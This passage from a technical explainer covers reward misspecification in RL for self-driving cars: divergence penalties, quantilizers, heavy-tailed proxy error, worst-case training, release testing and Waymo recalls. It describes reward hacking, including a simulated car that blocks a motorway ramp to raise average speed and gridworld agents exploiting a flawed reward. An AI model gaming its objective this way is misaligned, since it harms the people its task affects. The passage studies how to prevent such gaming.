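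With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. Suppose training raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the remainder accounts for at most 0.3 standard deviations of this gain, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. At a divergence of 1, the remainder could account for 0.6, more than the whole gain. The theorem then no longer guarantees an improvement, and the true reward may have fallen by up to 0.125 standard deviations.

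The example with a divergence of 0.25 is the best possible case, because the proxy can't rise by more than √χ² either. At r = 0.8, the team gets a guarantee only if training achieves more than 60 percent of the largest proxy gain possible at that divergence. At r = 0.5, the threshold is 87 percent. The change the hesitant car's team wants has a chi-squared divergence of 17 at a seven-second gap. If the team applied the theorem only to decisions at that gap, with r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by more than 2.5 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything.

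The theorem suggests subtracting λ · √χ² from the proxy during training, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A proxy with a higher r therefore needs a lighter penalty. The right-hand side of the theorem is zero for the baseline, so a policy that maximises that side can't earn less true reward than the baseline.

The learned policy may not earn more true reward than the baseline, even where a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such cases for every correlation between 0 and 1. In one, the car chooses between a good and a bad action in two-thirds of situations, and the baseline picks each half the time. The true reward is 1 for the good action, −1 for the bad one and 0 in the remaining situations. The proxy reward is 1, 0 and −1 in the same order, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Always choosing the good action raises the true reward by 0.82 standard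 deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than 0.60.

### Why limiting action probabilities is not enough

In general, limiting how far a policy's action probabilities deviate from the baseline's can't guarantee protection against a wrong objective. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on the average divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy beats the baseline on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

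The counterexample relies on a small probability repeated at every decision. A car drives normally until it starts to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, which it then does for the rest of the drive. The proxy rewards close following, although normal driving is better under the true reward. At each decision, the baseline switches to close following with a probability of 1 percent and the learned policy with 2 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a suitable mix of starting situations, the discounted share of time spent driving normally falls from a half to a third, even though the KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per decision.

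If the car makes decisions ten times as often, with the discount factor adjusted to match, each switching probability falls to a tenth of its value. The KL divergence falls to about 0.0004 nats, but the share of normal driving still drops from a half to a third. Whatever weight the team puts on the average action divergence, a short enough time step makes the penalty smaller than the proxy gain. Occupancy divergence doesn't shrink, because it depends on how much time the car spends following closely.

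### The cars that blocked the ramp

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of cars merging from a ramp onto a motorway. The policy controlled some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The baseline was an uncertified network trained to imitate that model. The proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward favoured short journeys.

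Without a limit, a car controlled by the trained policy stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop like this, so the correlation under the baseline did not reveal this failure.

| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
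| Baseline | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy without a limit | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| KL penalty on occupancy of situations and actions | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy of situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The KL penalty on actions closed 70 percent of the gap between the baseline and the policy trained on the true reward, and the chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed 84 percent. Action limits can therefore work well without a general guarantee, but they don't always. In the diabetes simulation, the KL penalty on actions scored −73.4 thousand, slightly below the baseline's −72.6 thousand, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy scored −47.6 thousand.

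The table shows the median of five runs at the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked using the true reward. A team training a real car doesn't have the true reward, and a wrong weight can make the result much worse. For the KL penalty on actions, a weight of 0.00025 gave −1.33, but 0.0001 gave −45.72. For the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, halving the best weight lowered the median only from −1.15 to −1.35, but the results varied widely between runs.

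Too heavy a penalty did much less harm than too light a one. With the KL penalty on actions at forty times its best weight, the policy still scored −2.11, slightly better than the baseline. A team that can't observe the true reward should therefore prefer a weight that seems too high.

This reward concerns traffic flow, not crashes. A blocked ramp is also easy to notice, because cars pile up behind it within minutes. The experiment provides little evidence that the same penalties would prevent a small rise in the crash rate, which might go unnoticed for millions of miles.

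### Limiting harms that nobody measured

Quantilizers offer protection without any assumption about correlation. Jessica Taylor developed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem of a wrong objective with a system told to make money on the stock market. If its objective leaves out the health of the market, the system has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

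A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by their score. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by how often the baseline takes them, and chooses among those actions in the baseline's own proportions. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. For any harm whose cost is never negative, this gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the baseline.

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make crashes, frightened cyclists and carsick passengers each at most ten times as common as under the baseline, even if nobody thought to measure them. It also scores highest among policies with a ratio cap of 1/q, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

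If the seven-second turn has the hesitant car's highest score, setting q = 0.1 raises the turn's probability from 2 to 20 percent. Raising it to 60 percent requires q = 1/30, and any harm could then grow thirtyfold.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9 from its baseline and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. Limiting either of those averages to the same value gives much weaker protection than the ratio cap. Suppose the baseline crashes in 1 turn out of 10,000, or 0.01 percent, and the team treats each turn as a single choice:

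| Limit | Highest crash rate it allows |
|---|---|
| Policy ratio of at most 10 | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 32% |

The quantilizer's bound covers a single choice, and its factor compounds over repeated decisions, like the ratio caps described earlier. The car can't avoid this by choosing among whole drives, because a good drive depends partly on what other people do. It could commit to one complete plan for each turn, but then it couldn't react if an oncoming driver sped up.

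The bound also depends on how often the baseline causes harm. If an uncertified imitation policy already crashes often, a tenfold increase would be intolerable. The evidence behind a certified baseline is directly useful here.

### When large errors are not rare enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The paper proves that if the error is heavy-tailed under the baseline, some policies score arbitrarily well on the proxy even after a KL penalty, while their true reward is almost the same as the baseline's.

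For example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, so an error above a million has a probability of 10^-18. A policy could produce such errors once in 1,000 choices and copy the baseline the rest of the time. The average error would rise by about 1,500, but the KL divergence from the baseline would be only 0.034 nats. The average true reward would hardly change if the outcomes with those errors had typical true rewards.

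The outcomes became 10^15 times as probable, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 35. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.22.

The chi-squared divergence of the heavy-tailed change is about 10^12, so even a light chi-squared penalty would discourage it. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues therefore still works with heavy tails, as long as the standard deviations are finite. In their language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty was more reliable than the KL penalty. At the best KL weight, one of five trained models won only 12 percent of comparisons with its baseline, while all five models trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52 and 54 percent. These results don't show that heavy-tailed errors caused the one failure.

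*Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the best policy under a KL penalty does increase the true reward. But the error is unlikely to be independent at an unprotected turn, because the reward may be most wrong about the quickest and riskiest turns.

The same contrast between heavy and light tails appears when training selects only outcomes with a high proxy reward. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore gain almost nothing from a heavy-tailed proxy, though its bound on harm would still hold.

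Many driving scores have a fixed range, which limits how much a simulator fault can add to them. A reward for every metre travelled has no such limit, so a fault that moved the car a kilometre in one step could add more reward than an entire drive. Capping the reward per step can prevent this, but a capped score can still leave out a very large harm.

### When no penalty weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether an occupancy penalty could favour the right policy at all. They used four gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. In one, the agent earns points for diamonds and loses points for rocks, until it flips a switch that makes rocks look extremely valuable. In each gridworld, they trained three policies: a safe baseline, one that exploited the flawed reward, and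 an ideal one that used the true reward. They then looked for a penalty weight that would rank the ideal policy above the other two.

A penalty weight that makes the ideal policy score highest may not exist. Suppose the baseline has a proxy reward of 0. The ideal policy earns 2 at a divergence of 1 from the baseline, and the exploiting policy earns 10 at a divergence of 3. The ideal policy beats the baseline only if the weight is below 2, and it beats the exploiting policy only if the weight is above (10 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 4.

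| Gridworld | Runs in which a suitable weight existed |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0–60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 40–100% |
| Tomato Watering | 0–30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% |

The ranges cover two divergences and two ways of turning the trained networks into probabilistic policies, with ten runs each. The penalty fails here because the good behaviour is too far from the baseline compared with the bad behaviour. The hesitant car could have the same problem, since the desired turn is a large change from the baseline and a dangerous shortcut might be a small one.

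However, the test only ranked three finished policies. Training with a penalty might produce a fourth that improves on the baseline without reaching the ideal, as happened at the motorway ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues did train policies in a tomato-watering gridworld, where the chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. Their baseline was a good policy with 10 percent random actions added, so training could improve it a lot without moving far from it.

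Opryshko and colleagues propose checking new experiences instead of limiting distance from a baseline. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains one copy of the policy with that experience and another without it. It discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower under the agent's current estimates of reward. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

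The method needs initial data without any exploitation, and it made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It also can't correct a flaw that the agent's estimates already contain. If the hesitant car's initial data gave high rewards to turns that forced other drivers to brake, the check would allow more of those turns.

### Training against the worst plausible objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. They derive a formula for that worst case, again in standard deviations:

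true gain ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain. For the earlier example with r = 0.8 and G = 0.5, the two bounds are:

| Chi-squared divergence | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The newer bound is tighter, but both bounds stop guaranteeing an improvement once the policy reaches the same divergence.

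Liu and colleagues also used the motorway ramp. Their baseline scored −1,004, compared with −2,280 in the earlier experiment, so scores can be compared only within each study. The worst cases below assume a correlation of 0.3 and are in standard deviations relative to the baseline. The last column covers only rewards that combine journey time, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead.

| Policy | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, three known features |
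|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues | −666 | −19,600 | −0.83 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Worst-case training with known features | −675 | −11,900 | −0.12 |

Worst-case training improved the general worst case by a factor of about 73, to −268, but the policy earned less true reward than the one trained with the ordinary occupancy penalty. It still had no guarantee of beating the baseline, because it would score far below the baseline under some reward function with the assumed correlation.

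The last column is much closer to zero because it excludes strange rewards that nobody would want. A team could do the same for driving by listing the features that matter, such as impact speed and other drivers' braking. The result would then depend on the list being complete.

These worst cases also exclude drives that reached situations the baseline never visited, where a correlation does not limit the reward. Liu and colleagues found that the policy trained with the ordinary penalty spent about 0.04 percent of its time in such situations, while the policy from worst-case training spent none. They attribute the difference partly to how thoroughly each method trains its discriminator, the network that estimates occupancy ratios.

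The method is sensitive to the assumed correlation. Of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with more true reward than the baseline. The ordinary penalty beat the baseline at seven of the nine corresponding weights, though those weights covered only about a twofold range. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst case, which they could calculate without knowing the true reward. That choice worked well here, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the value.

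### What the team would need to know about crashes

To use the guarantees based on chi-squared divergence, the team has to know the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. To use the result for KL penalties, it has to know the shape of the error's tail and whether the error is independent of the true reward. The team has to learn these before training, mainly from the baseline's drives.

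For some goals, the team can measure the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring a sample of the baseline's behaviour with the true reward and calculating a confidence interval for the correlation. If 100 turns gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86, and a cautious team would use 0.72. This could work for delays or passenger comfort, which vary on almost every drive.

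Crashes are too rare for a reliable estimate of the correlation between the proxy and a true reward that counts only crashes. If 10,000 turns include no crash, the true reward is zero every time and the correlation is undefined. If the baseline crashes once in 10,000 turns, 100,000 turns would include about ten crashes. The estimate would depend almost entirely on the proxy's scores in those ten turns, and the usual confidence interval would be unreliable.

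The correlation is also likely to be low. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 for a crash, and its other terms vary between turns with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of crashes. At one crash in 10,000 turns, the correlation between the reward and crashes is about 0.1. The team could raise it to 0.8 by subtracting about 13 for a crash, but this figure assumes that the simulator produces the same crashes as real traffic.

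Even if the team knew that the correlation was 0.8, the guarantee would be weak, because the standard deviation of a rare event is far larger than its average. At one crash in 10,000 turns, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the fall of 0.125 standard deviations in the earlier example would allow the crash rate to rise from 1 to 13.5 in 10,000.

The tail of the error distribution is just as hard to estimate, since 10,000 drives provide almost no information about errors that occur once in a million. The team can cap the score, but the cap doesn't limit the severity of harms that the score leaves out.

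A ratio cap requires an upper bound on the baseline's violation probability, which the team already has from its test drives, and a limit on the number of decisions. It does not require the correlation or the tail. For the hesitant car, the team could use the correlation to choose a penalty for delay and comfort, and a ratio cap at unprotected turns to limit crashes. But the seven-second turn requires a cap of 30, which is so loose that the team would still have to test those turns.

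## Testing a changed policy before and after release

Suppose the hesitant car's team has trained a policy that takes seven-second gaps 60 percent of the time. The guarantees for such a large change are too weak to justify releasing the policy, so the team has to compare it with the baseline, first in simulation and then on the road.

### Deciding what counts as no worse

If a test finds no significant difference between two policies, the test may simply have been too small. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the new policy is not much worse. Before seeing any results, the team chooses a margin m, the largest increase in risk it will accept. It releases the learned policy only if

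upper confidence limit of (p − p_b) < m,

where p and p_b are the violation probabilities of the learned policy and the baseline. A small test has a wide confidence interval, so it will usually fail this condition.

To choose the margin m, the team must judge how much extra risk to accept in exchange for a shorter queue. If a violation means breaking the European condition on oncoming traffic described earlier, and the team accepts at most one extra violation in 2,000 turns, then m = 0.0005. If a violation meant a turn that injures someone, the margin would have to be far smaller.

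Small margins can add up over many releases. If each release is allowed to be 5 percent worse than the last, the tenth could be 63 percent worse than the original, even though every release passed its test. The team should also compare each release with the original baseline.

### Running both policies through the same scenarios

In a paired test, both policies drive the same simulated scenarios, with the same traffic and the same random events. The team then counts the scenarios gained, where only the baseline failed, and the scenarios lost, where only the learned policy failed. For example, 10,000 unprotected turns might give these results:

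| | Learned policy passes | Learned policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 9,920 | 20 |
| Baseline fails | 30 | 30 |

The estimated change in violation probability is (lost − gained)/N, or (20 − 30)/10,000 = −0.001. Its standard error is about √(lost + gained)/N, or 0.0007. The upper 95 percent limit is −0.001 + 1.645 × 0.0007, or about 0.0002, so the learned policy passes.

The changed policy would have failed this test without pairing. If each policy had driven its own random set of 10,000 turns, with the same 60 and 50 failures, the standard error would have been √(60 + 50)/10,000, or about 0.001. The upper limit would have been 0.0007, above the margin. Pairing helps because both policies face the same scenarios, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

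A policy that chooses at random may wait in one run of a scenario and go in the next, so the team should repeat each scenario several times and compare failure rates.

Waymo's procedure had some of these elements. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company simulated each candidate release on a set of scenarios chosen for the area where the cars would drive. It scored every run for collisions and serious injuries, then compared the combined results with acceptance criteria. It also recorded which scenarios carried over from earlier releases and which were new. The repeated scenarios allow a paired comparison between releases, and the new ones help show whether developers have merely tuned the software to the old set.

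### How an average can hide a new failure

The learned policy in the example passed with fewer failures than the baseline. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 turns had a seven-second gap, and that all 20 lost scenarios were among those 400.

| Situation | Scenarios | Baseline failures | Learned policy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-second gap | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 22 (5.5%) |
| All other turns | 9,600 | 58 (0.6%) | 28 (0.3%) |
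| Total | 10,000 | 60 (0.6%) | 50 (0.5%) |

The failure rate rose elevenfold at the turns that training was meant to change, but total failures fell because 30 failures elsewhere were repaired. The team needs a separate margin for seven-second gaps, and engineers should examine all 20 lost scenarios individually. Policy editing, described earlier, also caused some new failures despite a large net gain.

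Separate margins require much more testing. Suppose a policy exactly as safe as the baseline has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 50 independent tests. It would pass all 50 only about once in 70,000 attempts. For the policy to have a 90 percent chance of passing all 50, each test needs enough scenarios that the policy would pass it 99.8 percent of the time. Running that many scenarios is feasible in simulation but not on the road.

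Overall crash statistics can hide similar variation. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower overall, 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin result may be due to chance because the sample was small, but even a real difference there would leave the overall average much the same.

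### How much driving reveals a 20 percent rise

A simulator can leave out what makes a policy dangerous, so the team also needs road data. Suppose the team wants to detect a 20 percent rise in crashes, and the old policy would average E crashes over the test distance. If the new policy has the same crash rate, its count will vary around E with a standard deviation of about √E. If the team raises an alarm when the count exceeds E + 1.645·√E, it will then have a false alarm about 5 percent of the time.

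If the crash rate has risen by 20 percent, the expected count is 1.2E. The alarm then has an 80 percent chance of going off when

1.2E − 0.84·√(1.2E) = E + 1.645·√E,

which gives E ≈ 165. The team therefore has to drive far enough for the old policy to have had 165 crashes.

Waymo publishes rates of 0.67 injury crashes and 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Early in 2026, Waymo said its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. The table uses these figures and an invented rate for hard braking by other drivers.

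| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking by another driver | 1,000 | 165,000 | 7 hours |
| Injury crash | 0.67 | 246 million | 14 months |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.01 | 16.5 billion | 79 years |

Showing that injury crashes have not risen by 20 percent takes a similar distance, about 260 million miles if the true rate is unchanged. A company that updates its software every few months will have replaced the policy before the test ends.

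These distances also assume that the team knows the old rate exactly. If the team measures both rates by running each policy on half the fleet, the test needs about 1 billion miles in total, or five years. Waymo's published record contains only about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate its rate to within about 15 percent either way. Those crashes also occurred under many software releases, so they don't isolate the rate for any one release.

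Hard braking gives an answer much sooner, but is useful only if it rises and falls with injuries.

### Releasing in stages

Before the learned policy controls any car, the team can run it in the background while the baseline drives. The software records what the learned policy would have done, which reveals unexpected differences without putting anyone at risk. This test can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the learned policy's choices, because the car never carries them out.

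A staged release then puts the new policy on a few cars and adds more as evidence accumulates. For a 95 percent chance that a new fault occurs at least once, the cars have to drive about three times the average distance between its occurrences, by the same arithmetic as for deaths.

Reliably detecting a fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles takes 300,000 miles of driving. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, one percent of it would need seven and a half weeks to cover that distance, and the fault would occur about three times. Releasing to the whole fleet would reveal the fault within hours, but it would occur about 40 times in the first week. Staging the release reduces the harm done before anyone can react, but it takes longer to reveal the fault.

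### The school bus recall

Waymo's school bus recall concerned a failure that first appeared with a particular release. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), every US state requires vehicles to stop for a school bus that is stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus.

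In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It covers 3,067 vehicles and the software releases from August 20, 2025 up to, but not including, November 5. Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its arm.

Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" field blank but explained the cause under the description of the defect. Its software had long included features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a Waymo car yielding to a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

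The stated cause is therefore an interaction between a new prediction method and an older feature. Waymo doesn't say in the filing why the new predictions had this effect, or whether the software parts involved were learned or written by hand.

A deviation limit that covers only the part of the software that chooses actions can miss this kind of fault. Given the same predictions, the old and new versions of that part may choose the same actions and so show zero deviation. The difference appears only when the team runs both complete systems on the same sensor data, so that each makes its own predictions. Even then, a difference lasting a few seconds beside a school bus would barely change an average over all driving.

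The first known event was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded too early. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses. On October 30 the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. It updated the fleet in stages between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

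Crash counts would not have revealed the fault. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. The affected software therefore drove roughly 18 million miles. At Waymo's published rate, about 12 injury crashes would be expected over that distance. A 20 percent rise would have added two or three, too few to notice, and the bus violations added none because they caused no collisions.

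A small pilot could also have missed the fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, about one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, one percent of the fleet at the time would have received a citation roughly every 75 weeks. Police don't cite every violation, so a monitor that recorded each early departure would have found the fault sooner. Simulating thousands of school bus stops would have been a more direct test, if the simulated traffic included whatever caused the software to classify the car as being in the way.

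### Violations after the fix

Waymo said its November software update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents since the start of the school year.

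At least one later violation happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on January 12 and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The account is preliminary, but it suggests that testing the driving software alone can miss failures of the whole service.

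In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. Most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had occurred after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA is still looking for their causes, which may include the original fault or other faults. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

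### The closed-freeway recalls

Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. In April, six drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes such events to cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", not recognising that they were in a construction zone, or both.

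That wording describes two different faults. The car may fail to recognise a construction zone, which is a perception problem, or it may recognise the zone but enter it to avoid something else, which is a wrong trade-off much like one made by a training objective with badly chosen weights. Waymo doesn't say in the filing how many events each fault explains, and it again left the cause field blank.

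The June remedy addressed both. Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It began installing the update on June 16 and resumed some freeway driving on June 25.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 11 closed-lane incidents followed, eight between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. On November 10, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of that month Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

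Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, about officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6.

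### A good crash record with recurring faults

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. An independent comparison covering about 50 million miles in four cities found 81 percent fewer. These results are strong evidence that the cars are much safer than the average human driver on the streets they use, although that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

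The recalls are consistent with that evidence. The school bus and closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they don't count as injury crashes. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82 percent figure doesn't measure whether its freeway driving is safer than people's. Comparing Waymo with people also doesn't measure whether one release is worse than the last. If an update raised Waymo's injury crash rate by 20 percent, its cars would still have 79 percent fewer such crashes than the human benchmark.

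These cases also provide little evidence about whether deviation limits work. No public document gives Waymo's deviation limits, if it uses any, and none shows that drift from a baseline caused the faults. The school bus filing connects a fault to a release, but that release changed a prediction method, and engineers may have replaced the method deliberately. The June freeway recall covers software from March 2022 to May 2026, so it doesn't connect the fault to any one update.

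### Checks for the team's own release

The team working on the hesitant car can set separate limits for each situation and agree in advance on what would make them withdraw the policy. The values below are illustrative.

| Situation | Intended change | Deviation limit | Reason to withdraw the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected turn, seven-second gap | Go 60% of the time instead of 2% | Go at most 65% of the time | Hard braking by oncoming drivers exceeds the agreed rate |
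| Unprotected turn, shorter gap | None | Go no more often than the baseline | One turn that forces emergency braking |
| Stopped school bus | None | Never move off before the baseline would | One confirmed early departure |
| All other driving | None | Same action probabilities as the baseline | Any repeated, unexplained difference |

After release, the team can reverse the roles from the background test, so that the learned policy drives and the baseline runs in the background on the same sensor data. The team can then measure deviation on the road far faster than crashes. After the policy has encountered 1,000 seven-second gaps, the standard error of the share it takes is about 1.5 percentage points. If the policy took 60 percent in simulation but takes 66 percent on the road, the real gaps differ in some way from the simulated ones.

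The team can't tell from deviation alone whether traffic has changed around the car, so it has to monitor outcomes too. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring during deployment to check whether performance still meets the measures the company based its approval on.

Rollback means returning the cars to the previous software. For events that also happen under the baseline, such as hard braking, the team needs a rollback threshold that is rarely reached by chance. If the team checks every week and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. Suppose the pilot cars would normally have ten hard-braking events a week. If the team rolls back when there are 22 or more in a week, the chance of a false alarm over a year is about 4 percent.

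That threshold would catch a doubled rate in about one week out of three, but a 20 percent rise in fewer than one week out of 100, so the team also needs a running total. At ten events a week, reaching the 165 expected events needed to detect a 20 percent rise would take about 16 weeks.

Rollback helps only if the previous software lacked the fault. According to Waymo, the school bus behaviour first appeared with the August release, so returning to the previous release should have removed it, along with any improvements made since. Waymo deployed a fix instead. The team with the hesitant car should keep the baseline installed and tested with the current maps and sensors, so that the team can return to it within hours.

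If older releases have the same fault, the team has to restrict where the cars drive. Waymo did this when it stopped freeway trips. According to NHTSA, it also tightened weather restrictions during a spring 2026 recall over flooded roads, while it was still developing a remedy. If the hesitant car has a fault at unprotected turns, its team could route its cars away from them until it understands the fault.
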